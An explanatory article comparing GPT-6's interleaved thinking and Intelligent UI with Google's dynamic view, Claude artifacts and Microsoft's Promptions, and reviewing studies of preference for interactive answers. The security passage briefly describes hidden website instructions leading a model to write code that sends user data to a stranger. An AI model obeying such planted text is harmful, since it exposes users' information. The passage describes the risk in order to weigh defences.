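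Some users want interactive elements that keep working over a long period. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, zitongzhang098 gave the example of a workout plan. ChatGPT can write the plan, but the user then has to type in what they did at each session. The reply said the team would log a request for components that accept both clicks and typed changes and "carry that state into future reasoning, memory, tracking, and plan adjustments". If this were built, ChatGPT could remember next month that eight people came for the roast and half a kilo of beef was left over.

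For now, OpenAI has other products for things people want to keep. Since 29 September, eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users have been able to turn a conversation into a Page, a shared document that ChatGPT can add charts and interactive content to. Plus and Pro subscribers can publish small websites, called Sites, and keep editing them in ChatGPT. A family that cooks the same roast every Christmas could keep its planner in either one.

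## Does GPT-6 answer faster?

GPT-6 probably starts its answers sooner than the model it replaced, at least when a question needs a lot of reasoning or a web search. Whether it also finishes them sooner is less clear. In a one-line summary for Swedish readers, OpenAI promises faster answers without saying whether they start sooner or finish sooner.

### How interleaved thinking works

A reasoning model normally works through a problem in separate text before it writes its answer. If it needs information from the web, it runs a search, waits for the results, reads them and perhaps searches again. Until it starts writing the answer, the user may see a progress message, but nothing they can use.

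With interleaved thinking, GPT-6 can switch between the two kinds of writing. Suppose someone asks how to replace the door seal on a washing machine and which nearby shop has one in stock. The model can write the repair instructions from its training while it searches for shops, then add the shop underneath. A model that finishes its research before answering would delay the instructions too, even though they don't depend on the search.

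OpenAI has not explained how ChatGPT does this, but its developer guide describes a very similar feature called "async tool calling". It lets GPT-6 continue reasoning, call other tools or answer independent parts of a request while the developer's application runs a tool. The developer marks the tool as asynchronous. When the result is ready, the application sends it back with the identifier of the original call so the model can match the two.

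Writing while a search runs helps only if useful parts of the answer don't depend on the search. If someone asks whether a mountain road is open tonight, everything useful depends on the search. The model can write about mountain roads in general while it waits, but it can't give the answer any earlier.

Interleaving also doesn't save time by itself. A language model usually generates one token at a time, so it isn't reasoning while it writes the answer. A question that needs 10 seconds of reasoning and 8 seconds of writing takes 18 seconds whether the model interleaves the two or finishes reasoning first.

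A search is different because it runs on other computers, so the model can write while it runs. Adding a 6-second search to the same question brings the total to 24 seconds if everything happens in turn. If the model writes for 5 of those 6 seconds, the total falls to 19. GPT-6 could therefore finish some answers sooner, mainly those with slow searches and plenty to write in the meantime. But it may need extra sentences to connect the late findings to the early text, or to correct that text.

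This suggests that Free and Go users gain less speed than paying users on questions that need no search. Their ordinary answers use Instant, which does little reasoning, so there is less waiting time to cut.

Speed also depends on OpenAI's servers and the user's plan. OpenAI explains in an article on GPT-5.6's efficiency that one turn in Work or Codex can involve many model requests and tool calls. Codex might read source code, search a deployment history, edit a file and run tests before it replies. A chat answer that needs several searches works the same way on a smaller scale, and OpenAI can speed it up by improving its servers without changing the model. The $500 Pro plan also includes Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra that is available only in Work and Codex. If ChatGPT felt faster after 7 October, interleaved thinking may be only part of the reason.

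### First words and finished answers

Here are some invented timings for the washing machine question, in seconds after the user presses send.

| What the user sees | Model that finishes thinking first | Model with interleaved thinking |
|---|---|---|
| First useful words | 20 | 3 |
| Name of the shop | 21 | 24 |
| End of the answer | 28 | 30 |

The second model cuts the wait for the first useful words from 20 seconds to 3, or by 85%, but its time to the finished answer rises from 28 seconds to 30, or by about 7%. Whether it is faster depends on which time is measured, so a company could truthfully advertise it as 85% quicker to respond even though it takes longer to finish.

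I think most people would prefer the second model here.

Someone reading at four words a second needs about 25 seconds to read 100 words of repair instructions, so the name of the shop appears before they finish. But the interleaved answer is worse for a person who already knows how to fit a seal and only wants the shop, because they wait 24 seconds instead of 21.

A timing test also shouldn't count opening words that have no content as an answer. Otherwise, a model could score very well by writing "Let me look into that" after half a second. ChatGPT's voice feature deliberately uses similar phrases. According to OpenAI, the version released on 15 October has a wider range of them to tell people that it is searching. That makes sense in a spoken conversation, where silence can seem like a dropped call.

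### Which speed figures are missing?

OpenAI gives no speed figure, in seconds or as a percentage, in its release note of 7 October or in the Swedish summary. Neither includes an earlier model for comparison or a description of a test. A percentage quoted from the launch is hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures the time to the first words or to the finished answer, and whether the questions needed a web search.

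For paying users, the natural comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI revised for Chat in August, at the same thinking level. Comparing the old model at High with GPT-6 at Instant would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Even comparing both at Medium is imperfect, because the two models may do different amounts of reasoning at that setting.

The release note also has little on the quality of web search. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 can add findings as it goes, which is about when they appear. It does not claim there that the model finds better pages, reads them more accurately or cites them more reliably. A model could easily get faster at searching without getting better at it, for example by stopping after the first plausible page.

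The independent tester Artificial Analysis lists four suitable measures of speed in *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)*, its page about an older ChatGPT model: time to first token, time to first answer token, output speed in tokens per second, and time per task in minutes. The first two can differ widely for a reasoning model, because its first token may be part of its reasoning rather than its answer.

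People often mix these measures up. In *GPT-5.6 Sol*, an article on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, Blanco (2026) examined a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol produced its first token in under 100 milliseconds. Artificial Analysis had measured up to 129.5 seconds through OpenAI's official service for developers, more than a thousand times as long. Blanco concluded that the claim was unconfirmed. The longer figure probably includes a lot of reasoning, so it doesn't mean people waited two minutes for a simple reply in ChatGPT.

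There appear to be no independent timings of ChatGPT itself since 7 October. Tests of the developer service can't fully replace such timings, because ChatGPT has its own search tool, instructions and app.

It may already be too late to time the October release accurately by opening ChatGPT. In mid-November, GPT-6.2 was available only in Work and Codex, but OpenAI has since begun to offer it in Chat. According to OpenAI's help page, users whose menu shows GPT-6.2 now get it under "Latest" at every level from Instant to Extra High, where available. A test in December could therefore measure GPT-6.2 instead of GPT-6.

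Paying users can still make a rough comparison, since GPT-5.6 Sol remains in the menu. They would need to ask both models the same questions several times at the same thinking level, and record when each answer starts, when the needed fact appears, and when the answer ends. Turning off "Layout and visuals" would help, because an answer with a chart and three tabs takes longer to write than a paragraph.

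### Research on answering while reasoning

Xie and colleagues had tested the general idea before OpenAI released it. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they trained models to alternate between thinking and answering on questions with several steps. For instance, a model has to identify Steven Spielberg before it can say in which country the director of *Jaws* was born. An interleaved model can give his name before working out the country.

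Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and rewarded correct intermediate answers as well as final ones. Across five datasets and three training algorithms, their method cut the time to the first token of the answer by more than 80% on average compared with thinking first and answering afterwards. Accuracy on the first attempt also rose, by 19.3% in the best case, which suggests that answering early doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

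It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT. The models in the experiments used no external tools, so no search result could arrive late and contradict what they had already written. The questions also had intermediate answers that a program could check during training, which many questions people ask ChatGPT do not have.

Liang and colleagues took a more cautious approach in *Plantain* (2025). Their model shows a plan for the task, then thinks and answers. Compared with models that think first, it cut the time to the first response by over 60% and improved first-attempt accuracy by about 6% on mathematics and coding problems. The saving is less impressive than it looks because the first response is only a plan. But a user who sees from the plan that the model has misunderstood the request can stop it before it spends a minute on the wrong problem.

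### What if the early answer is wrong?

The main objection to interleaved thinking is that the model may write something it later has to correct. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes. The model writes "6 pm" from memory, then searches and finds that the museum closes at 4 pm in winter. If the correction appears three paragraphs later, a user who has already stopped reading could arrive after closing, whereas a slower model would have given only the right time.

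The early mistake may also affect the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using questions such as whether a given number is prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When the researchers showed the models those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%. So in many cases the models could recognise a claim as false but had made it to support an answer they had already given.

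Those models are more than three years old, and GPT-6 can reason further and look things up after its first sentence, so it should be much better at changing its answer partway through. However, OpenAI describes GPT-6 as adding findings to an answer, and does not explain in the release note what happens to earlier text that the findings contradict.

The risk is much smaller if the model starts with things the search can't change, such as how to fit a door seal. The model can also leave a placeholder for the closing time, like the one for the beef in the roast planner, though this is harder in an ordinary sentence.

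Being careful in this way has a drawback. In OpenAI's example about cycling to Ocean Beach, the better answer began by telling the user that they would stay dry, which the model can't write without the forecast. If GPT-6 starts writing while it waits for the forecast, it can either guess about the rain or begin with the advice about windbreakers that OpenAI had been trying to remove.

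## How does Intelligent UI differ from what Google, Anthropic and others offer?

Intelligent UI differs from its closest equivalent, Google's dynamic view, mainly in how the model makes the interface. GPT-6 arranges parts that OpenAI's developers have already built, while Google's Gemini model writes a new web page for each prompt. Gemini can therefore produce pages that nobody at Google planned for, but they take longer to appear and sometimes contain programming errors.

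Intelligent UI is also part of ordinary ChatGPT answers, whereas users have had to select Google's dynamic view from a menu. But Google has other interactive answers that appear without a menu, and some of them are older than Intelligent UI. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, can write small programs too, and Microsoft has a prototype in which generated controls adjust a text answer.

### Ready-made parts or new code?

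Vercel's *Generative User Interfaces*, a guide for web developers, describes a simple way to build answers from ready-made components. A developer gives the model a conversation and a set of tools. The model decides whether to call a tool, and the app puts the data the tool returns into a component. If someone asks about the weather in Lisbon, for example, the model could choose a weather tool and give it the city, and the app would show Lisbon's temperatures in a forecast panel designed by a person.

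Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) call this approach "Templated UI" in *Generative UI*, a paper from Google's research division. Their example is a 2023 update to Google's own chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. In their own system, by contrast, the model writes the whole interface.

Intelligent UI is closer to the templated design than to Google's, but it is more flexible than the weather example because GPT-6 can combine several components in one answer.

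A library makes answers faster, because a new web page needs its own layout, colours and code for every button. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 300-token description of components takes 3 seconds and a 6,000-token web page takes a minute. These numbers are invented, but Leviathan and colleagues report that their system often needs a minute or two. They also report that streaming cuts the wait by about half, because people can start using a partly drawn page. They tested the system with Gemini 3, which is now a year old, so newer models may well be quicker.

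Writing code allows a much wider range of interfaces. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, shapes that repeat their own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Gemini made a page with sliders that build a snowflake-shaped fractal step by step, and two drawings where moving the mouse over one changes the other. OpenAI's library surely has sliders, but its developers would have had little reason to add those two drawings in advance. The wider range matters much less for a tool like a bill splitter.

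Answers built from a shared library are more consistent because the buttons look and work the same every time, so people only have to learn them once. Pages that a model writes from scratch can each look different. Gemini's page on the history of clocks, for instance, had a dark background and a timeline that moved as the user scrolled.

Google can reduce this variation by changing the model's instructions. The researchers replaced a short passage about style with detailed rules for colours and fonts, and the new pages followed them, even in their generated pictures and icons. Rules like these make the pages look alike, but a date field might still work differently from one page to the next.

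A generated page is also a program that runs on the user's device, which creates a security problem. Browsers can run the page in a sandbox, a restricted area where its code can't reach the rest of the app. But the page may need outside access, for example to load pictures. If the page can contact any address, hidden instructions on a website the model read earlier might lead the model to write code that sends the user's information to a stranger.

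Components reduce this risk but don't remove it. The model can only request what the components allow, but a form made entirely from approved parts can still ask for a password, and a link can still lead to a fraudulent site.

When OpenAI fixes a component in its library, the fix applies to every later answer that uses it. An error in generated code may exist on only one page, and if the user asks for a new version, that version may have a different error. But if a feature is missing, ChatGPT users have to wait for OpenAI to add a component, while Gemini can often write the code for it.

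Newer models make far fewer coding errors. Leviathan and colleagues tested their system with different Gemini models on general prompts and found output errors in 60% of results from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none from the two Gemini 2.5 models or Gemini 3. The sample seems to have been about 92 prompts, so the newer models' true error rate may not be zero. A model that fails on 1% of pages would still have roughly a 40% chance of completing 92 without an error, and the researchers list occasional code errors as a limitation.

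Reliability is therefore a weaker reason to use a fixed library than it was two years ago. Speed and consistency are still good reasons, particularly in a chatbot that answers hundreds of small everyday questions for each request to explain fractals.

OpenAI and Google each use more than one design. Separately from Intelligent UI, OpenAI lets ChatGPT users preview some kinds of content and run Python programs from code blocks. Google added product listings and comparison tables to the Gemini app in November 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, their prices come from its Shopping Graph, a database of more than 50 billion product listings. A standard table filled from a database is a sensible choice for prices, because a model that writes them itself may get them wrong.

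### How Google's dynamic view makes a page

Google launched dynamic view on 18 November 2025, together with Gemini 3. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), a blog post with the same title as their paper, describes the system as Gemini 3 Pro with tools, long instructions and software that corrects the output. One of its example prompts is "Create a Van Gogh gallery with life context for each piece". The system builds a page like that in roughly five steps.

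1. Google's system sends the prompt to Gemini with a long set of instructions. These cover the goal, how to plan the page, examples, the required format, a manual for the tools and tips for avoiding common errors.
2. Gemini plans the gallery and uses tools such as web search and image generation. A tool's results can go back to Gemini or directly to the user's browser. Gemini needs to read the facts about Van Gogh's life before it can write about them, but a picture can go straight to the browser, which saves time.
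3. Gemini writes the page in the three standard languages of the web: HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour.
4. Small programs called post-processors correct common faults that remain in the code. Others report errors and analyse the page.
5. The browser displays the page, and the user can start tapping and scrolling.

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-6, Google's researchers describe no special training for dynamic view and rely on a general model with good instructions.

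The instructions matter less than their length might suggest, and most of the ability evidently comes from Gemini itself. In one test, the researchers compared the full instructions with a minimal version that explained only how to find or generate images and how to produce a valid page. The full version scored 1,553 and the minimal one 1,496 on Elo, a rating system from chess. With that gap, raters would be expected to choose the page made with the full instructions about 58% of the time.

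A version without the passage on design philosophy and its examples scored only 1,451, lower than even the minimal version. A long list of technical rules may make the pages worse if nothing explains what the rules are for, though a 45-point difference could also be partly chance.

The finished page can contain much more than the user asked for. Android Authority describes it as a mini app or website with tabs, images, maps and fields, which holds the answer and other information that might be useful. This suits someone who wants to explore a subject at length, such as Van Gogh.

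### Where can people use Google's interactive answers?

Google offers generated interfaces in the Gemini app and Google Search under several names. Dynamic view is the most ambitious, but most people will probably see one of the others.

Google released a second experiment in the Gemini app, visual layout, on the same day as dynamic view. It produces a magazine-style page with photos and interactive modules. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) give the example of an itinerary for a three-day trip to Rome, which the user can adjust over several turns. The modules include prompts for feedback, which Gemini uses to change the plan.

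Google has explained less about how it builds visual layout than about how it builds dynamic view. Visual layout may well use more ready-made parts, since Google writes that Gemini designs and codes a unique page only for dynamic view. According to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*, visual layout uses existing pictures from approved websites, whereas dynamic view can also create new ones, which count towards the user's daily image limit.

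In April 2026, Google was still gradually releasing both features as experiments, and some people had only one of them. Users had to open the Gemini website on a computer, click Tools and select the feature before typing a prompt. Dynamic view did not work in the mobile app. Google announced no change to this in its release notes up to the end of July, but it also left a major interactive feature from April out of those notes, so these limits may still have changed.

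That feature lets Gemini generate interactive simulations and 3D models inside a chat. PPC Land's *Gemini app now builds interactive simulations from a single prompt* dates the announcement to 9 April and says the model writes the code and runs it as part of the answer. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google expands Gemini's interactive models to even more users* that Google began offering it in August to customers of Workspace, its software suite for organisations.

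On 19 May Google went further and changed ordinary Gemini answers, which can now include timelines and pictures within the text. For some topics, users of the Pro model can also zoom into the layers of a detailed image or watch a narrated video of 30 to 60 seconds. Google says Gemini works out the best way to organise the information for every prompt. OpenAI promised much the same for ChatGPT almost five months later, though its list of examples includes more working tools, such as calculators and bill splitters.

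In November 2025, Google also added generated interfaces to AI Mode, the conversational part of Search. At first, only US subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans could use them, and they had to select "Thinking" from a menu. Robby Stein, who runs product development for Search, said on a podcast that he had used the feature to teach his daughter about lift, the force that keeps a plane in the air. The model made a small window with arrows showing the forces.

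(PPC Land gives 18 December as the start date in Search. That was the day of the podcast, and Google's own announcement is a month older.)

Google has since tried to reach a much larger audience. In June 2026, it planned to give everyone free interactive visuals in AI Mode that summer (McNeal, 2026, *AI Mode in Google Search will soon let everyone build interactive diagrams*). On 19 August, Southern (2026, *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*) reported that the technique had started to reach AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on ordinary results pages.

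AI Overviews matter more than AI Mode for this comparison because people see them without opening a chatbot. Someone who types a question about mortgage payments into Google might get a calculator above the links. *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) describes this as possible competition for websites that offer such calculators.

The latest change came in November 2026 with the model Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Diaz (2026) says in *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that it makes Search easier to use, with visual responses and a better understanding of what people ask. Other updates to AI in Search had come in mid-October, about a week after OpenAI released Intelligent UI.

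Google was therefore first with most of this, and it offers interactive answers in more places. OpenAI's version is simpler to explain because it has one name and appears in the same chat window as everything else. A Gemini user who wants an interactive answer may have to know whether to ask for a simulation, open the Tools menu or go to Search.

### What can Claude do?

Claude has had a feature called artifacts since 2024. When a user asks for something substantial, such as a document, a chart or a small web app, Claude can create it in a panel beside the conversation. Conklin and colleagues group artifacts with OpenAI's Canvas, where ChatGPT and the user edit a text or program together, and Vercel's v0, which turns a written description into an interface.

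Artifacts use the code-writing design for interactive tools. If a student asks for a budget planner, Claude writes the program and shows it running in the panel. The student can then ask to add a row for rent, and Claude changes the code.

An artifact is therefore something the user keeps and improves, while Intelligent UI mainly presents an answer. The same student might get a small calculator inside ChatGPT's reply, use it once and scroll past it. The artifact would be better for a budget that has to last all term, but a separate panel would be excessive for working out each person's share of a pizza.

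Claude can also put visuals inside the conversation, which is closer to what ChatGPT does. Like Anthropic, OpenAI separates these visuals from longer-lasting interactive content, which its users can build in Pages and Sites.

Artifacts are also easier to share than most generated answers. Users can publish one and send a link, so other people can open the planner without reading through the conversation.

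### Microsoft's Promptions

Microsoft Research's *Promptions* describes a prototype that instead uses generated controls to change what the model writes.

Suppose someone types "explain inflation". One part of the system processes the prompt and the earlier conversation to identify useful choices, such as the reader's level of knowledge or whether to include examples. It gives each choice a starting value based on the prompt. The app displays the choices as checkboxes, toggles or radio buttons (only one of which can be on at a time). Another part then writes the explanation according to those settings. If the user changes "beginner" to "economics student", it rewrites the explanation.

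The controls in Promptions look much like those in a ChatGPT calculator, but each click makes the model write a new answer instead of recalculating a formula. This is slower and uses more computing power, but it can change the tone, length or subject of a whole text, which a formula can't.

The design is component-based: the model chooses the options, and the app draws them with a few standard controls. Because the model doesn't write interface code, the worst likely failure is a set of useless options.

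In Microsoft's study, people preferred controls generated for their prompt over a fixed set, and found them more effective for controlling the AI. Many of those with the fixed set still wanted more control. However, the study compared two kinds of controls, so it doesn't show whether people would rather have none and just type "make it harder".

Microsoft presents Promptions as an experiment that developers can adapt for their own software, not as a feature of Copilot, its main chatbot. The idea would fit well into ChatGPT, where users who want a simpler explanation usually have to ask for it in words.

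### Interfaces from outside developers

Some interactive elements in ChatGPT come from other companies. In December 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* listed Booking.com, Canva and Expedia among the companies whose apps worked inside a conversation. The American property site Zillow also had an app, which lets people browse homes for sale on an interactive map.

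Zillow supplied that map. ChatGPT decides when to suggest the app but doesn't design its interface. A road trip map in an Intelligent UI answer can look very similar, even though GPT-6 chose its contents and layout.

Zillow has its own listings, so its app can map the homes for sale without the model having to search for them. An outside app can also connect to the user's account with the company that runs it. GPT-6 can make a map for almost any subject, including ones no company has built an app for, but it can use only the information it already has or can find.

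It also affects who receives the user's information and who is responsible for mistakes. ChatGPT is at fault if its road-trip map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, but if Zillow's map still lists a home that sold last week, the more likely cause is Zillow's data.

OpenAI has since made these interfaces more capable. On 29 September 2026, about a week before Intelligent UI, it announced that plugins, the packages people now use to add such features, could include interactive panels, sidebar views and forms. Plugins can also open and edit certain types of file. Users can work in a panel and ask ChatGPT about information they select there. Plugins work in Chat, Work and Codex, so people can see interactive panels in parts of ChatGPT that don't have Intelligent UI.

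The companies behind plugins have their own commercial interests, and ChatGPT has not always kept these clearly separate from its answers. In late 2025 it suggested apps automatically when they seemed relevant, and TechRadar found that the suggestions looked extremely similar to ads. OpenAI admitted that it "fell short" and said it was looking at controls to let users reduce or turn off the suggestions. Because Intelligent UI makes ordinary answers more visual, users may find it harder to tell at a glance whether a panel with a button comes from OpenAI or from a company that wants to sell them something.

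Gemini also connects to other companies' services. In May 2026 Google added OpenTable, Canva and Instacart, so people can, in a chat, book a restaurant table or order groceries for a recipe.

### The main features compared

Saving and sharing are the least clear part of this comparison. OpenAI lets people share a ChatGPT conversation through a link, but it is unclear whether a calculator in the conversation still works for someone who opens the link. Google's instructions for dynamic view and visual layout explain how to watch videos, switch tabs and find image sources, but not how to save or share a page.

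| Feature | Who can use it | Automatic? | How it is built | Saving and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent UI in ChatGPT | Free, Go, Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, except at the Pro thinking level; Edu unclear | Yes | GPT-6 arranges OpenAI's components | Users can share the chat by link; unclear whether controls still work |
| Dynamic view in Gemini | Some users, on a computer (April 2026) | No, users select it under Tools | Gemini writes a web page | No steps in Google's instructions |
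| Visual layout in Gemini | Some users (April 2026) | No, users select it under Tools | Photos and interactive modules; details unclear | No steps in Google's instructions |
| Simulations in Gemini | Gemini app users since April 2026; Workspace since August | Users ask in a normal chat | Gemini writes and runs code | Unclear |
| Generative UI in Google Search | AI Mode: US subscribers at first, with free access for all planned for summer 2026; AI Overviews since August | Yes in AI Overviews; AI Mode first required "Thinking" | Gemini writes code | Unclear |
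| Artifacts in Claude | General release in 2024 | Claude can create one itself or on request | Claude writes a document or program | Users can publish and share them |
| Microsoft's Promptions | Developers, as an experiment | Yes, with each prompt | A model chooses options for standard controls | Depends on the developer's app |
| Plugins in ChatGPT | Depends on the plugin, plan and workspace | ChatGPT may suggest one, or users can ask | Outside developers build the interface | Depends on the plugin |

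## Do people prefer interactive answers to text, and do they learn more from them?

In published tests, people usually preferred a generated interface to a text answer, sometimes by more than five to one. The margin was much smaller when they asked their own questions. Fewer studies have measured whether interactive answers help people learn or finish a task, and their results are mixed. None of the studies below tested Intelligent UI.

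### Google's preference study

Leviathan and colleagues tested the system behind Google's dynamic view, which writes a new web page for each prompt. They took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also put together 100 prompts of their own, mostly requests for information.

Two raters judged each pair of answers to the same prompt and could choose either answer or neither. The answers came in five formats: Gemini's page, a page by a professional web developer, the top Google Search result, a chatbot answer with the usual headings and bullet points, and a chatbot answer in plain text.

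On the LMArena prompts, raters preferred Gemini's page 82.8% of the time and the ordinary formatted answer 13.9%. On Google's own prompts, they preferred the page by 90.5% to 6.5%. Each figure is based on roughly 180 to 200 judgements, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

The raters' judgements didn't take speed into account, because the researchers had generated every answer in advance. A page often took a minute or two to generate. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg might like a page with a built-in timer, but probably wouldn't want to wait two minutes for it.

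Another comparison in the study suggests that layout matters a great deal even without interaction. Between two chatbot answers with no sliders or buttons, raters chose the one with headings and bullet points 81.1% of the time and the plain one 1.1% of the time. Some of the preference for Gemini's pages may therefore come from their pictures and layout. The study had no attractive but static page, which would have separated the effect of appearance from that of interaction.

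People much preferred pages made by newer Gemini models. On the information prompts, Gemini 3 had an Elo score of 1,739 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 1,362, which implies that raters would choose Gemini 3's page about 90% of the time. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they would choose it about 72% of the time. Fewer coding errors can't explain Gemini 3's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made none on these prompts. If the trend has continued, today's models probably make better pages than the models in the study did.

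### How Gemini's pages compared with human work

For the comparison with web developers, Google hired 18 freelancers, who each made between 5 and 20 pages. Each page took about three to five hours and cost Google $100 to $130. The researchers published the pages as PAGEN so that others can test their own systems against them.

The developers' pages beat Gemini's by 50.0% to 35.3% on the LMArena prompts. Google describes its pages as at least comparable to the developers' in half of cases, which includes both Gemini's wins and ties. On the information prompts, the developers won by 55.5% to 30.0%, and Gemini's wins and ties together made up 44.5%.

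I think this is still an impressive result for pages made so quickly, but the developers worked under some odd conditions. Although they could use AI tools, Google didn't answer questions about unclear prompts. It also told them to make the pages highly interactive and avoid long text, even for a prompt like "what is a good recipe for a potato soup?" The study therefore doesn't show how Gemini's pages would compare with a recipe that a good food writer had spent three hours on.

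### The Generative Interfaces study

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with a different system. The researchers had Claude 3.7 write 100 queries, such as "How can I learn piano effectively?", on ten subjects. Half the queries were shorter than 15 words and half gave more detail. The system turned each query into a small web app.

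The 428 annotators lived in the United States, had degrees and regularly used chatbots. Three of them compared each pair of answers, and the majority decided the winner. They also judged the answers on seven qualities, including clarity, efficiency and appearance.

Annotators preferred the apps to text answers from GPT-4o by 69% to 30%. They preferred the apps to Claude 3.7's text answers by 84% to 12%, but that comparison was less fair. Claude had made an artifact alongside its text in 26% of cases, and the researchers removed it, so annotators may sometimes have seen only an introduction to the missing artifact.

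Annotators preferred the apps to GPT-4o by the widest margin on appearance, 80% to 13%, and by the narrowest on efficiency, 54% to 41%.

Preferences also varied by subject. Annotators preferred the apps in 93.8% of cases for data analysis and visualisation and 87.5% for business strategy, but only 50.0% for advanced AI and machine learning. The researchers suggest that ordinary text still works well for explanations with a lot of mathematics. These rates are rough because each subject had only about ten queries.

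The apps did somewhat better on queries that called for something interactive (80%) than on general questions (73%), and the figures were the same for detailed and short queries. Text did best when the task was easy. One annotator preferred the chat answer for a high-school mathematics curriculum because it "clearly and informatively illustrates the steps". Another liked how the app divided the information into manageable pieces for a training programme for healthcare professionals, which had many more parts.

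The system could take several minutes to respond because it revised each app up to five times. It also made an app for every query, even when nobody needed one. The researchers propose adding a classifier to identify which queries need an interface. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 to make this choice itself.

### What happened when people asked their own questions?

Chen and colleagues also asked 76 people for five questions like those they normally ask a chatbot. Each person then compared a text answer with an app for each of their own questions. The apps' lead shrank to about ten percentage points.

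| Comparison | Preferred the interface | Preferred text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, LMArena prompts | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Google, its own information prompts | 90.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, against Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues, against GPT-4o | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues, people's own questions | 50.8% | 41.1% | 8.2% |

The last row is probably the best guide to everyday use, because these people knew what they wanted from the answer. Their questions included personal and emotional ones, which the 100 written queries barely covered. But the researchers also switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash for both kinds of answer, which may have contributed to the smaller lead. With five answers from each of 76 people, some of the ten-point gap could also be chance.

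About 30% of people preferred the app for at least four of their five questions, and 18% preferred text that often. The other half's preference depended on the question.

This is a good argument for a chatbot that can do both. One that always made an app would have given these people the answer they liked less about two times in five, and one that always wrote text would have done so about half the time. A chatbot that usually picked the format they preferred would do better than either. The value of Intelligent UI may therefore depend as much on how well GPT-6 chooses between apps and text as on how good its interfaces are.

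### What can a rater's preference show?

A preference rating shows which answer someone would rather have, and sometimes that is most of what matters. For example, if a person wants to browse a Van Gogh gallery for fun and enjoys it, the page has worked.

Raters' preferences are less informative for practical questions. A rater who compares two answers about potato soup doesn't have to cook it, so they may not notice a missing ingredient, but they can easily see which answer looks better. When Chen and colleagues sorted the annotators' comments, visual appeal was the most common theme, at 23.4% of comments. Only 6.8% were about the relevance and efficiency of the content, and the apps' advantage was smallest there.

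Good design can also make the same advice seem more reliable. For the question "How do I conduct market research?", annotators described the app as more professional, although many thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that polished presentation may make people too confident in an answer that contains mistakes.

Most raters also saw these interfaces only briefly. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may lose interest in animated timelines and get tired of tapping through tabs. But people might also come to like the interfaces more as they get used to them. One annotator preferred the chatbot because people already know how to use it, and found the app "somewhat complex and unfamiliar". A study that followed the same people for a month could show which effect is stronger.

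Finally, the choice of prompts can favour interfaces. Google's information prompts include a maze generator, a robot boxing game and a drawing game for ten-year-olds, which are hard to provide in a paragraph. They also include "is 897 prime?", which needs only a "no" and a short explanation. The overall result depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers included. The random LMArena sample avoids this problem, but people who visit a site for comparing chatbots may ask unusual questions.

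### Do people finish tasks faster?

Generated interfaces can reduce the back-and-forth in a conversation. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), researchers from the University of Hong Kong and Microsoft gave six people 100 tasks such as booking a flight or changing a reservation. For each task, three people typed their answers to the system's questions and three used a generated form. The form reduced the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2.

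This makes sense, since a form can ask for the date, cabin class and seat all at once. But the researchers counted each form as one exchange, however many fields it had, so the result doesn't show that people saved time. On 85 of the 100 tasks, most of the people who used the form found the wait for it to appear acceptable.

The researchers also included only tasks on which the forms had worked every time in earlier runs. In a separate test where an AI model played the user, 416 of 1,200 sessions ended without a valid interaction with the form. Some forms made the task impossible, such as one that let the user select only one hotel when they needed two. In a typed conversation, the user could name both hotels.

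*TaskArtisan* (2026) compared generated widgets, small tools that people can combine, with a chatbot for data analysis. Ten of 12 participants completed every step with the widgets, and seven of 12 did so with the chatbot. Total time did not differ significantly (25.3 minutes with the widgets and 21.9 with the chatbot). People took longer to set up their analysis with the widgets but repeated it faster.

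Similarly, a savings calculator in ChatGPT is probably worth the extra wait only if someone wants to try several interest rates.

Other experiments compared chat with interfaces that already existed, and they didn't find a consistent winner:

- *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested help that appeared directly inside complicated data software. People finished tasks in 182 seconds on average, compared with 242 seconds when a chat assistant helped them. The difference in accuracy was not significant.
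- In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), people who started with an AI chat had the shortest average time, 46.6 seconds, but it didn't differ significantly from the times for a traditional interface or a mixture of the two.
- In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), 12 of 20 people rated a chatbot as more useful than a ready-made dashboard. Only two preferred the dashboard, and six rated them equally.

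The dashboard result is a counterexample to the preference studies. Charts and controls don't always beat conversation, particularly when a person can ask for the number they need. But a generated interface might have done better than this dashboard, because it could have shown only the information relevant to the question.

### Do people learn more?

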